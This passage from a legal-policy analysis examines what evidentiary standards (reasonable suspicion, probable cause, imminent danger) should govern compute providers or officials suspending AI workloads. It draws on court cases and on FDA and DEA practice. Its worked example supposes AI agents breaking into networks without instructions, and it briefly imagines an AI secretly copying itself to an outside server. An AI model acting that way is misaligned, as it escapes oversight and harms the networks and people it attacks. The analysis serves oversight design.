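The standard applied only to facts. The authorities needed reasonable grounds to believe that Mugesera had given the speech and that it had conveyed a certain message to its audience. Whether such a speech amounted to a crime against humanity was a question of law, and they had to be right about it. The same distinction could determine whether a compute provider is protected. If a statute allowed suspension when an AI system was "attacking" a network, a provider that made a reasonable mistake about what the job was doing would keep its protection, but a provider that knew the job was collecting public web pages and wrongly thought this counted as an attack would lose it.

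In practice, suspicion and belief are hard to tell apart. Canadian judges describe the difference as one between possibility and probability, but anything possible has some probability, and under Mugesera even reasonable grounds to believe something may not make it more likely than not. The court itself split over the difference in R. v. MacDonald (2014). Police answering a noise complaint in Halifax met a man who opened his door slightly, held something "black and shiny" behind his leg and twice failed to say what it was. It was a loaded handgun. Most of the judges thought the officers had reasonable grounds to believe that they were in danger. The others would have required only suspicion for a safety search, and doubted that the facts supported anything stronger. A data-centre engineer on a night shift will not draw the line more reliably than judges with plenty of time, which is a good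 reason for a suspension law to list some facts that always meet the threshold.

### Relying on what other people report

Information about a dangerous workload will often pass through several people before it reaches whoever can stop it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a similar chain of communication in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996).

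The Provisional IRA murdered Kurt Konig, who worked for the caterers of police canteens in Londonderry, in November 1985. The European Court of Human Rights' *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001) gives the British government's account of what the police knew when they arrested Gerard O'Hara over the murder. Four informants who did not know of one another had each named the same four people, including O'Hara, a prominent member of the Irish republican party Sinn Fein. Special Branch told a superintendent, who briefed an inspector, who briefed a detective constable. Police held O'Hara for six and a half days and released him without charge. He denied any involvement and sued. At the trial, the constable said only that the inspector had told him O'Hara was involved.

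The law allowed a constable to arrest anyone whom he "has reasonable grounds for suspecting" of involvement in terrorism. This is a suspicion standard, despite the words "reasonable grounds". Lord Hope's test has a subjective part and an objective part, according to the barrister Magrath's (1996) summary for The Independent, *Officer had reasonable grounds for arrest of suspect*. The constable must genuinely suspect the person, and a reasonable person with the same information must be able to share the suspicion. The constable's own opinion of how good the grounds are makes no difference. The information may be second-hand or anonymous, and it may turn out to be wrong, particularly in an emergency.

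An order to make an arrest does not by itself give a constable reasonable grounds for suspicion, however senior the officer who gives it. Lord Steyn contrasted this with McKee, an older case under a statute that let a constable arrest anyone "whom he suspects of being a terrorist". That statute did not require reasonable grounds, so a superior's instruction could supply the suspicion, and the constable did not have to ask the reasons for it. O'Hara still lost. The evidence about the briefing was so thin that the trial judge was "only just satisfied" that the arrest was lawful, but O'Hara's lawyer had not questioned the constable about it in detail.

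The Court of Appeal's decision in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008) concerned the arrests of a man's wife and brother in England ten days after the September 11 attacks. The trial judge found that the officer who arrested the wife had reasonable grounds and that the officer who arrested the brother did not. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge that an officer cannot make up for what he doesn't know by assuming that his superiors have better information. It also stressed that the threshold for suspicion is low.

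At a cloud company, a network analyst might see the traffic, a support agent might take the victim's call, and a manager might order the suspension. Under the House of Lords test, the manager would have to know the main facts, which the analyst could supply in a short written summary. A suspension by software alone would fail the test's subjective part, so a law meant to allow automatic suspensions would have to drop that part or require a person to confirm each suspension quickly.

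O'Hara told the European Court of Human Rights that the test invites abuse. If only the arresting officer's knowledge counts, a superior with bad motives can give an honest subordinate a false story. A compute provider's sales director could do the same to its security desk. British law partly addresses this, because the police may be liable for a briefing officer who claims to have reliable information but does not. A suspension law would need a similar rule that holds the company responsible for whoever started the false alarm.

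### A record that others can test, and the fear of hindsight

Under an objective standard, the lawfulness of a suspension does not depend on who was on shift, and a reviewer can judge it from the written facts without deciding whether anybody was sincere. In the Canadian and British cases, the police or the prosecution had the burden of producing the facts. If a provider had the same burden, a customer would not have to prove what the provider's staff were thinking.

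The main objection to an objective standard is that it would make providers hesitate. Once an alarm is known to be false, the innocent explanation looks obvious. A provider that expects a judge to see it that way may wait for more evidence while the intrusion continues. Internet companies made much the same complaint to Congress in 2002.

Legally, reviewers may consider only what the decision-maker knew at the time. The Supreme Court of Canada excluded anything police learn after a search from this assessment, and Lord Hope judged the grounds for an arrest as of the moment it was made. A provider therefore keeps its protection if its reasonable suspicion proves wrong, but if it suspends a customer without reasonable suspicion, it can't justify the decision by citing an intrusion discovered the next day.

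The rule is clear, but a judge who knows how a suspension turned out may find it hard to ignore the outcome. A provider can reduce this risk by writing down what it knows before it acts. The size of the risk also depends on the penalty, since a provider would fear an order to restore the workload much less than damages for a lost business. AWS and Google both chose to include the word "reasonably" in their own suspension clauses, so they apparently find an objective standard workable, although their caps on liability must make it easier to accept.

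### How Congress lowered the threshold for detaining food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to hold food where it is, without first going to court. Congress created this power in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 and loosened the conditions for using it in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on 4 January 2011. The old conditions appear in FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) and the new ones in an FDA interim rule (2011).

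| | Before 3 July 2011 | Since 3 July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | "credible evidence or information" | "reason to believe" |
| What it must indicate | "a threat of serious adverse health consequences or death to humans or animals" | that the food is "adulterated or misbranded" |

Lawyers and journalists mostly presented this as a lower standard of evidence, but the change in the required harm (second row) probably matters more. Under the Canadian definition, a reasonable belief also has to rest on credible information, so the change in the evidence standard (first row) may be fairly small. The required harm fell substantially, because a food can be misbranded for having a wrong label without being a danger to anyone. *The “Smoking Gun”*, an editorial in the trade magazine Nutritional Outlook, reported that the American Herbal Products Association had raised the change of criteria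 with the agency.

The FDA declined to define "reason to believe", saying it would decide case by case. Its *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2013) confirmed the interim rule without changes. Detention is still limited to 20 days, or 30 in some cases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Adopts Final Rule Authorizing Broad Authority to Detain Food* (2013).

The agency later adopted the same test for drugs. *Final Regulation Makes It Easier for FDA to Seize*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explains that a product might already have injured consumers by the time the FDA had proof or permission to detain it. The same argument applies to AI agents that are breaking into networks. A lower threshold does not by itself mean many more detentions, since an agency may seldom use a broad power.

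Legislators who want faster suspensions could likewise keep the required strength of belief and change what the provider has to believe, for example by requiring evidence of an intrusion rather than of a coming catastrophe. But a power to suspend for any breach of a provider's policies would go too far, much like the power to detain food for being mislabeled.

### What a compute provider could write down

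A provider that can't read a customer's model or prompts can still see a good deal from outside. It could state, for instance:

- which organisations the job contacted, when, and how much data moved in each direction
- whether the connections were ordinary page requests, repeated attempts to log in or probes of one network port after another
- how the traffic differed from the same customer's jobs in previous weeks
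- what the customer had said the job was for, and whether any of the organisations had agreed to a security test

Other facts, such as that a customer is new, paid in advance or is renting an unusual number of chips, are nearly useless as evidence. Like buying a last-minute ticket with cash, they fit many innocent people, and they would support a suspicion only alongside much stronger evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada also refused to let police treat someone's silence as a ground for suspicion, because a right to silence would then be worth little. By the same reasoning, a provider shouldn't treat a customer's refusal to hand over confidential prompts as a ground for suspicion.

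The alarm itself can also be wrong. Boris reacted to a cooler with no drugs in it, probably because the smell had spread from the bag next to it. Network monitors have a similar limit, since they detect patterns rather than intentions. The Supreme Court of Canada wanted judges to consider a dog's results both in controlled tests and in the field, and it held that a search method that catches an inordinate number of innocent people can't be reasonable. A provider should therefore know how often its alarm has been right, because if 99 of the last 100 alerts were false, another alert adds very little evidence by itself.

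### The worked case under both standards

The answer depends on the time and on what the law requires the provider to suspect or believe.

| Claim about the workload | Hour 0 | Hour 6 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is breaking into other networks | Suspicion, if the traffic looks like attempted break-ins | Belief | Belief |
| The agents are acting without instructions | Neither | Suspicion | Belief |
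| The model would do the same or worse elsewhere | Neither | Suspicion at most | Suspicion |

At hour 0, contact with dozens of unrelated organisations may not support even a reasonable suspicion, because any program that collects web pages does the same. If the provider also sees the job trying passwords on login pages, the suspicion becomes specific and probably reasonable. The provider has to weigh the customer's denial but need not spend hours investigating. A reasonable belief would require more evidence, such as a successful login at one of the organisations followed by a large transfer of data out of it.

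A legislature could match the two standards to the severity of the response. Canadian law does this when it allows police to have a dog sniff a bag on reasonable suspicion but requires reasonable grounds to believe before they arrest its owner. On reasonable suspicion, the provider could block the job's connections to the organisations it seems to be attacking. Cutting off the whole network is harder to justify on suspicion alone, because it would also take down any live service that the customer runs from the same job. To stop the job, the provider would need reasonable grounds to believe that it is carrying out an attack.

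By hour 6, the victim's report, if it matches the provider's own traffic records, gives the provider reasonable grounds to believe that the job is breaking into at least one network. The provider could then stop the job and would keep its protection even if the report later proved wrong. A message from a supposed police officer saying only "suspend this customer" would not be enough. The rule against relying on bare orders would also stop forgers who offer no facts.

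If the law required the provider to believe that the agents were acting without instructions, the provider would have to wait for the forensic report on day 3 before stopping the job. Whatever the law requires, the provider can use that report to justify keeping the job stopped, but not to defend a decision made at hour 6.

By then the customer has been offline for most of three days on the provider's word. The European Court of Human Rights found that the police had enough evidence to arrest O'Hara, but that they still violated his right to prompt review by holding him for six and a half days without bringing him before a judge.

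## Probable cause and what the US Constitution asks of summary suspensions

US constitutional law, like the European court in O'Hara's case, treats the evidence for a detention and the speed of its review as separate questions. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is the source of probable cause. The due process clauses require fair procedure when the government takes someone's liberty or property, and they limit summary suspensions, which take effect before the person affected has a hearing. Both limit only the government, so a provider that suspends a customer on its own initiative need not satisfy either. They matter when an official orders the suspension, or when the provider is so closely tied to the government that courts treat it as the government's agent.

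### A fair probability

In *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that probable cause concerns the practical probabilities on which "reasonable and prudent men" act in everyday life. Under the modern test, from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge asked for a search warrant must decide whether, given all the circumstances, there is "a fair probability" that police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place.

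The Gates case began with an anonymous letter to the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, in May 1978. Its writer claimed that Sue and Lance Gates made their living selling drugs. According to the writer, Sue would drive their car to Florida, leave it to be loaded with drugs and fly home, and Lance would fly down and drive it back. A detective learned that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents saw him arrive, go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

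The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Illinois courts that the letter alone was not enough for probable cause, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or had real knowledge. The detective's checks made up for this, although everything he confirmed was innocent and the writer was wrong about Sue flying home. The Illinois courts had required a tip to pass two separate tests, one for the informant's reliability and one for how the informant knew. The Supreme Court replaced these with a single judgment in which strength on one point can offset weakness on the other.

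Officials could assess a tip about a workload in the same way. Suppose an anonymous employee of the customer warned that the customer's agents would start probing a particular hospital's network at 2 a.m. If traffic to that network began at 2 a.m., the tip would be much stronger evidence, even if the first connections looked harmless.

### What judges think the number is

Despite its name, probable cause doesn't require a belief to be more likely true than not. *Probable Cause with Teeth* (2020), a law review article, traces this point to Texas v. Brown (1983), in which Justice Rehnquist wrote for a plurality of the Supreme Court that the belief need not be "more likely true than false". The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* also places the standard below fifty percent, but the Court has refused to say how far below.

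Researchers have nonetheless asked judges to express probable cause as a percentage. The law professor Orin Kerr cites a 1982 survey by C.M.A. McCauliff, in which 166 federal judges gave answers ranging from 10 to 90 percent, averaging 44.5 percent. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reported a similar survey of 124 judges, almost all from state trial courts, conducted between 2007 and 2012. It also includes recalculated averages for McCauliff's survey, so her figure for probable cause differs slightly in the table.

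| Standard | McCauliff's survey, average | Later survey, average | Later survey, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30.9% | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | 56.0% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical answer was from the average. For suspicion and probable cause, it is much larger than the gap between the two averages, so some judges evidently required a higher probability for suspicion than others did for probable cause. The later survey covered judges who happened to attend certain training courses, so its averages may not hold for judges in general. Its finding that judges disagree widely is probably more reliable, since McCauliff found the same.

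Some judges set the threshold for probable cause very low. Judge Boggs, quoted on the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy, thought that any chance above 5 or 10 percent was more than a hunch and could be probable cause. TeachPrivacy objected that police could then justify almost any search that wasn't random, and questioned what number would be left for reasonable suspicion, a lower standard.

A suspension law that used the term "probable cause" would therefore leave unclear whether 30 percent confidence was enough. It would still rule out some suspensions, because the Supreme Court said in Maryland v. Pringle (2003) that the core of probable cause is a reasonable ground for believing someone is guilty. This makes probable cause about as strong as the Canadian standard of reasonable grounds to believe. The main differences are that probable cause is tied to crime and that a judge often has to approve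 the action first.

Kerr also notes that warrant applications usually omit steps that turned up nothing, and always omit steps the police never took. A provider's record of a suspension could have the same gap. If it listed forty suspicious connections but left out a check that found no unusual outflow of data, the evidence would look stronger than it was.

### An alarm with an uncertain error rate

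In June 2006, a Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris refused a search, so the officer walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo signalled at the driver's door. The officer found none of the five drugs that Aldo could detect, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, the officer stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same door, but the officer found nothing of interest.

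The officer had kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests. Florida's highest court held that he could not have probable cause without a record of the dog's false alarms. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan argued that field records can hide a dog's misses and overstate its false alarms. If a dog misses hidden drugs, nobody searches the car or learns of the miss. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have correctly smelled drugs that are no longer there. Controlled tests avoid both problems because the testers know where the drugs are.

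If a dog has done well in such tests, a court can presume that its alert provides probable cause. The defendant may still argue that the tests were too easy, cite the dog's field record, or show that something went wrong on the day, for example that the handler prompted the dog. Harris gives field records less weight than the Canadian decision in Chehil does.

A provider could test an automated alarm by running planted attacks on its own network alongside harmless jobs, such as web crawlers and authorised security tests, and recording which jobs the alarm flags. If courts followed Harris, a government suspension based on a well-tested alarm would start with a presumption in its favour. A new alarm could qualify without any field history, as a newly trained dog can. The customer could respond that the tests had included no jobs like its own.

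But this approach may be too generous to network alarms. A provider can often find out whether an alert was false by asking the organisations that the job contacted, so its field records should be more informative than a dog's. Good test results also don't show how often an alert will be right when very few real jobs are attacks. EPIC, a privacy group, told the court in Harris that new detection techniques need supporting research and national standards. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course and earned a certificate from an independent company, although it had expired, but alarms for AI workloads have no obvious equivalent to either.

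### Dangers that are not crimes

Probable cause normally concerns a crime or evidence of one, so it is poorly suited to dangerous AI. A model that copies itself to another rented server, or that could help someone design a weapon, may be very dangerous before anyone has broken the law.

The probable cause standard can have a perverse effect even when AI agents break into networks. The main federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access computers without authorisation. Evidence that the agents acted without instructions therefore makes it less likely that the customer committed this crime, though the victims are no better off.

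The U.S. Supreme Court has adapted probable cause to dangers that are not crimes. San Francisco prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let a housing inspector into his flat for a routine inspection without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Court held that the tenant had been entitled to insist on a warrant. But it also held that the city could get one based on a reasonable assessment of conditions in the whole area, even if it had no reason to think that his particular flat was unsafe.

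The court weighed the public need for inspections against the intrusion. Fires and epidemics can spread through a city, and some hazards, such as faulty wiring, can't be seen from the street and may be unknown even to the occupant. The court considered the inspections a limited invasion of privacy because they were not aimed at finding evidence of crime. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant procedure for commercial premises too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it let workplace safety inspectors obtain warrants by showing that they had chosen the site under reasonable standards.

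A dangerous capability in a model is a little like faulty wiring, because the compute provider can't see it from outside and the customer may not know about it. Under a law modelled on Camara, officials could inspect every training job above a certain size without suspecting any particular customer. But the decision is a weak basis for suspensions. The court accepted general evidence about an area, such as its age, because an inspection is a fairly small intrusion. It did not suggest that such evidence would justify emptying a building. Inspections could instead give officials better evidence about a model before an emergency arises.

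### Emergencies

Police don't need a warrant in an emergency that leaves no time to get one, known as exigent circumstances, but they typically still need probable cause if they are investigating a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026) concerned a different kind of emergency, in which officers were trying to save someone's life.

William Case told his ex-girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then silence, and called the police. Through the windows of his house, officers saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. They went in about 40 minutes after arriving. Case was hiding in a closet, and when he burst out holding what looked like a gun, an officer shot and wounded him.

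The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the entry. The officers needed an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside was seriously injured or about to be. Kagan distinguished this standard from reasonable suspicion, which the Montana court's test had resembled, and also declined to require probable cause. She thought the law of probable cause, which concerns finding contraband and evidence, would fit awkwardly outside criminal investigations.

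This rule seems a better model for an emergency suspension than probable cause, because an official can apply it without identifying a crime. But it isn't much clearer about how strong the evidence must be. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* notes that earlier decisions had not specified how much proof officers need, although one said they don't need "ironclad proof" of a life-threatening injury. The rule also covers only serious physical harm, much like the emergency exceptions in the Stored Communications Act.

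Case argued that the police were the main danger, because he had tried once before to provoke officers into shooting him. The court treated this as one circumstance to weigh with the others. An official ordering a suspension should likewise consider whether it would take down a service that a hospital depends on. Kagan also stressed that officers who enter to give aid may not search further than the emergency and their own safety require. By analogy, an official who halted a job to stop an attack would need separate authority to read the customer's files.

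Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, traced the rule to the common law, which lets private citizens enter someone else's property when this reasonably appears necessary to prevent serious physical harm, even if the danger turns out not to have been real. A compute provider might use a similar argument to defend against a legal claim not covered by its contract, at least where lives were at stake. Gorsuch noted that courts demanded much stronger proof in a 1772 case about confining a person in a madhouse for two months. A workload is property, so the more lenient rule for entering property is the closer comparison.

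### When a provider acts for the government

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) examines when a compute provider that searches its customers' data becomes a government agent. The Supreme Court has not given a clear test, and the federal appeals courts use different ones. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others find government action if officials compelled the search, or if the company was performing a public function or cooperated with the government. One court weighs the government's role and control against the company's aims.

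Most of the relevant cases involve internet companies that scan for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires these companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Partly for this reason, the Sixth Circuit held in United States v. Miller (2020) that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned its customers' files. In United States v. Bebris (2021), Facebook needed only to state that it had an independent business purpose for scanning. Lu thinks compute providers enforcing their own usage policies could make the same argument. The argument would be much less convincing if a new law made them look inside encrypted data they had never examined.

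Lu writes about searches, but courts would probably apply similar tests to suspensions, because the Fourth Amendment also covers seizures. A provider has a business reason to stop a job that is attacking other networks, since the attack could damage its reputation and get its addresses blocked. The provider would probably remain a private actor under a law that merely permits such suspensions. If a law required it to suspend jobs on an official's instruction, the government would be compelling the suspension and would itself need enough evidence. An official's informal request is harder to classify. The phone company employees who worked inside the FBI's offices would have had trouble showing they were acting independently.

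Lu reports that appeals courts are split on whether officials can open a file without a warrant when software flagged it but no employee looked at it. Two have said no, because the officials would learn more than the company had, and two have allowed it. A provider that plans to give the government evidence from a flagged job would be safer if an employee first reviewed that evidence for the provider's own business reasons.

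### Suspending first and holding the hearing later

A government order to stop a job would interfere with the customer's use of its own model and data, so the customer could probably claim a right to due process. The government must usually offer some kind of hearing before it takes away property, but in four cases the Supreme Court allowed it to act first and hold the hearing afterward.

North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908) began when city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company refused, and the city blocked its deliveries. The court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing, and did not set a minimum level of evidence that inspectors needed. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit. An honest and reasonable mistake would not protect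 them. Applied to AI, this rule would make it easy for officials to suspend a workload, but they would be liable for damages if they were wrong.

Barry v. Barchi (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing if it had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that he had been at least negligent. The state still lost because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing after the suspension began, so the trainer could have served all 15 days before anyone decided whether the suspension was justified.

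In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a bank president whom the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had suspended after a grand jury indicted him for a felony. The Court said the indictment gave "substantial assurance" that the suspension was not baseless. It noted that the law required the FDIC to find only that his continued service "might" threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. The Court also accepted a timetable under which he could wait up to 90 days for a decision after requesting a hearing, reasoning that he too had an interest in the FDIC not deciding too hastily.

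In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university suspended a campus police officer without pay after police arrested him on drug charges. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed his interest in his pay, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in acting quickly. It held that he had no right to a hearing before the suspension, because the arrest and formal charges provided reasonable grounds for it. Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week, but the university kept him suspended. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether he had received a hearing soon enough after the suspension.

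None of the four decisions required more than probable cause before a temporary suspension. In the last three, though, the evidence came from a laboratory test, a grand jury or the police, so it did not depend on the judgment of the official who ordered the suspension. An agency that suspended a workload because its own staff found the traffic worrying would have no such outside support.

Mallen also suggests a way to draft a threshold. The regulator needed solid evidence of one fact, the indictment, but had to show only a possibility of future harm. A suspension law could require solid evidence that a job had broken into a network, but only a finding that letting it run might cause serious harm.

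### The worked case under probable cause

If the provider suspends the job on its own initiative, neither probable cause nor due process applies at any of the three times. Suppose instead that Congress has authorised a federal agency to order suspensions on probable cause to believe that a workload is being used for a crime.

At hour 0, the agency's evidence resembles the letter in Gates before the detective had checked it, and is probably not enough. A tested alarm could help, but only if the tests measured how well it detects intrusions. If it only flags unusual connections, even a perfect test score wouldn't show that the job was breaking in anywhere. Repeated password attempts at several organisations might be enough, because an attempted break-in can itself be a crime. The emergency rule in Case would help only if there was good reason to think someone faced serious injury, for example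 because the agents were interfering with hospital equipment.

The victim's confirmation at hour 6 corresponds to the detective's checks in Gates. If its details match the traffic, there is a fair probability that the job contains evidence of a crime, even though nobody knows who is responsible. The agency could then order the suspension, and the victim's report would supply the outside support that the court relied on in Mallen and Homar. If the statute instead required probable cause to believe that the customer was guilty, that standard would be harder to meet.

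The forensic report on day 3 finds that the agents acted without instructions, which settles that question in the customer's favour. If the statute made suspension depend on the customer's guilt, this finding would undermine the case for keeping the system suspended, even though it is the best evidence that the system is out of control. A statute that made suspension depend on an intrusion would avoid this problem, because the report confirms that the agents broke in.

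By then the customer should have a hearing date. The court accepted a wait of up to 90 days in Mallen, but a company whose live service is offline could fail long before that, and judges would have to weigh this. The agency could not safely postpone the hearing until after the three-week evaluation. If the suspension lasted three weeks, the customer would have served all of it before anyone heard its objections, which is what the court found unacceptable in Barchi. If the victim withdrew its report in the meantime, the agency would be in the same position as the university in Homar after prosecutors dropped the charges, and the need for a prompt hearing would be even greater.

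## Imminent danger

Unlike probable cause, which sets a level of certainty but no time frame, imminent danger requires that the harm be near. A law that uses the phrase without defining it doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that the harm is real.

Suppose an engineer is certain that a cracked dam will fail within ten years, and puts the chance of it failing tonight at one in twenty. Being certain to fail within ten years doesn't make the failure imminent. A failure tonight would be imminent, but it is unlikely. If a law allowed evacuation for "imminent danger" without defining the term, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether tonight's risk qualifies. Some AI laws and bills, including a draft bill from Anthropic, also use the word "imminent", so it matters how older laws have handled it.

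### Workplaces, mines and hazardous waste

Three US safety laws combine timing and certainty in different ways.

| Law | How sure | What harm | How soon | Who orders the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13) | "could reasonably be expected to cause" | "death or serious physical harm" | "immediately", or sooner than normal enforcement could remove the danger | A federal court, at the Labor Secretary's request |
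| Mines (Mine Act, section 107) | "could reasonably be expected to cause" | "death or serious physical harm" | Sooner than anyone could put the hazard right | A mine inspector, on the spot |
| Hazardous waste (Resource Conservation and Recovery Act) | "may present" | "substantial endangerment to health or the environment" | "imminent" | A federal court, including in a private citizen's lawsuit |

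The workplace wording comes from *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. The mine definition comes from FMSHRC, the commission that reviews mine-safety orders. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the waste provision in a 2010 ruling on a citizens' lawsuit.

Under both the workplace and mine laws, a danger is imminent if it could kill or seriously injure someone before the usual remedy removes it. Neither law sets a fixed number of hours, so harm that is weeks away might count if the usual remedy is slow. Both laws also have an objective test of how certain the harm must be, although the word "could" makes that test looser than "would" would.

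Workplace and mine safety rules differ mainly in who can order work to stop. A workplace inspector who finds people digging in a trench that is about to collapse can warn them and ask the employer to stop, but only a judge can order it. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders nearly everyone out of that area. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its cause are gone.

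The company can contest the order, but review may be slow. In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, an inspector had issued a withdrawal order because the drivers of some diesel mining vehicles had a limited view. The case dates from 1990, and FMSHRC decided it in October 1991. This kind of hazard is also hard to call imminent, since a vehicle with a blind spot has it every day and may run for years before it hits anyone.

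When a judge orders workers off a site, the workplace law lets some stay to keep a continuous process able to restart. A suspension law could similarly allow a few minutes to save an AI job's state before stopping it.

The waste law requires the least certainty. It covers waste that "may present" an endangerment, and an endangerment is itself only a risk of harm. The law is stricter about timing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), KFC had cleaned up petroleum on its property on a county's orders. Three years later it sued the Meghrigs for the cost, arguing that the petroleum had once posed an imminent and substantial endangerment. KFC lost. *Meghrig v. KFC W., Inc*, a summary by the legal publisher ELR, explains that the threat must be present now, although its impact may come later.

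Chemicals seeping towards a town's well would meet this test even if they would take five years to arrive, but not if someone had already removed them. By the same reasoning, an AI system that had secretly copied itself to an outside server would pose an imminent threat even if it did nothing with the copy for a year.

A danger can also stop being imminent when someone interrupts it. ELR's *Crandall v. Denver, City & County of* describes a lawsuit by airport employees over aircraft de-icing fluid. The airport had stopped full de-icing at the gates, but the employees argued that it might start again. The court held that this possibility was not enough, because no condition at the airport, either at the time of trial or expected soon, threatened anyone's health. A customer whose job a provider had paused could similarly argue that the possibility of the job resuming is not enough.

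### How Congress defined imminent danger for drug suppliers

Drug manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle controlled drugs such as opioids. To take a registration away, the DEA normally serves an order to show cause, and the registrant can argue its case before losing the registration. But if the DEA finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", it can issue an immediate suspension order, which takes effect before any hearing.

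For decades the statute did not define "imminent danger." Congress added a definition in the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*. According to DEA's *Administrative Actions*, the registrant's failure to meet its legal obligations must now create "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse if the registration stays in force. *Bill Aimed at Curbing Prescription Drug Abuse Passes in House* reports that an earlier version, which passed the House, would have covered "present or foreseeable" health risks, and these would have been much easier to show.

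The counts up to 2017 come from *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The 2025 counts come from a Justice Department budget summary, *Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)*. US fiscal years begin in October, so the Act became law about halfway through fiscal year 2016.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
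|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |
| 2025 | 41 | 135 |

The Washington Post reported in 2017 that an Act of Congress, passed under heavy lobbying from the drug industry, had made immediate suspension orders almost impossible to use. The Press Herald later reported Inspector General Michael Horowitz's reply that most of the decline came before the Act and that there was too little data to judge the Act's effect. The numbers support Horowitz on timing, since immediate suspensions fell from 59 in 2011 to 5 in 2015, while the wording of the law stayed the same.

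Horowitz's office heard several explanations for the fall, including a court case. In February 2012 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, because the DEA's evidence did not show him how the company was an imminent threat. He ruled for the DEA later that month, after seeing evidence that it had not given him at first. A DEA lawyer recalled the judge criticizing the agency for "cutting corners". A manager who had worked on the case said that the DEA's use of immediate suspensions then began to "slow down". If she was right, one judge's reaction raised the threshold in practice four years before Congress changed the wording of the law.

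Another explanation was that the earlier numbers were unusually high. Two operations against Florida pain clinics and their suppliers led to the immediate suspension of 63 registrations in 2011 and 2012. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 orders issued nationwide from 2010 to 2012, but only one order in the next five years. Orders outside Florida also fell sharply, so this can't be the whole explanation.

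The DEA's investigators and lawyers also had a relationship that a former acting head of the agency called "toxic". In March 2015 investigators asked the lawyers to suspend a California doctor immediately. They had photographs and text messages showing that he gave opioids to three young addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and patient records needed to prove improper prescribing in an administrative case. The investigators took the case to prosecutors instead, and the doctor later pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison.

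The DEA gave its own reasons, including a nationwide fall in prescriptions, more voluntary surrenders of registrations in the first few years, and poor training. It also told reporters that it had taken away about 900 registrations in each of the previous eight years, so immediate suspensions were not its main way of removing suppliers. They mattered because registrants could keep doing business during the slower process, which began with an order to show cause. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days after a judge's recommendation to make a final decision on such an order.

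The Act therefore did not cause the original fall, but it may have delayed a recovery. The DEA can still issue immediate suspensions under the new definition. It issued 41 in 2025, close to the 2012 level, though it might have issued more under the old law. One reason the definition is workable may be that it includes "abuse of a controlled substance", which is much easier to show than an imminent death.

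The DEA has also used the power against distributors since the Act. Its *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) records that it suspended a Louisiana company in May 2018. The DEA soon withdrew that suspension, but did not publish its final decision on the company's registrations until five years later. In February 2026 it suspended a Kentucky distributor, citing violations found "in recent years", according to a DEA press release (2026).

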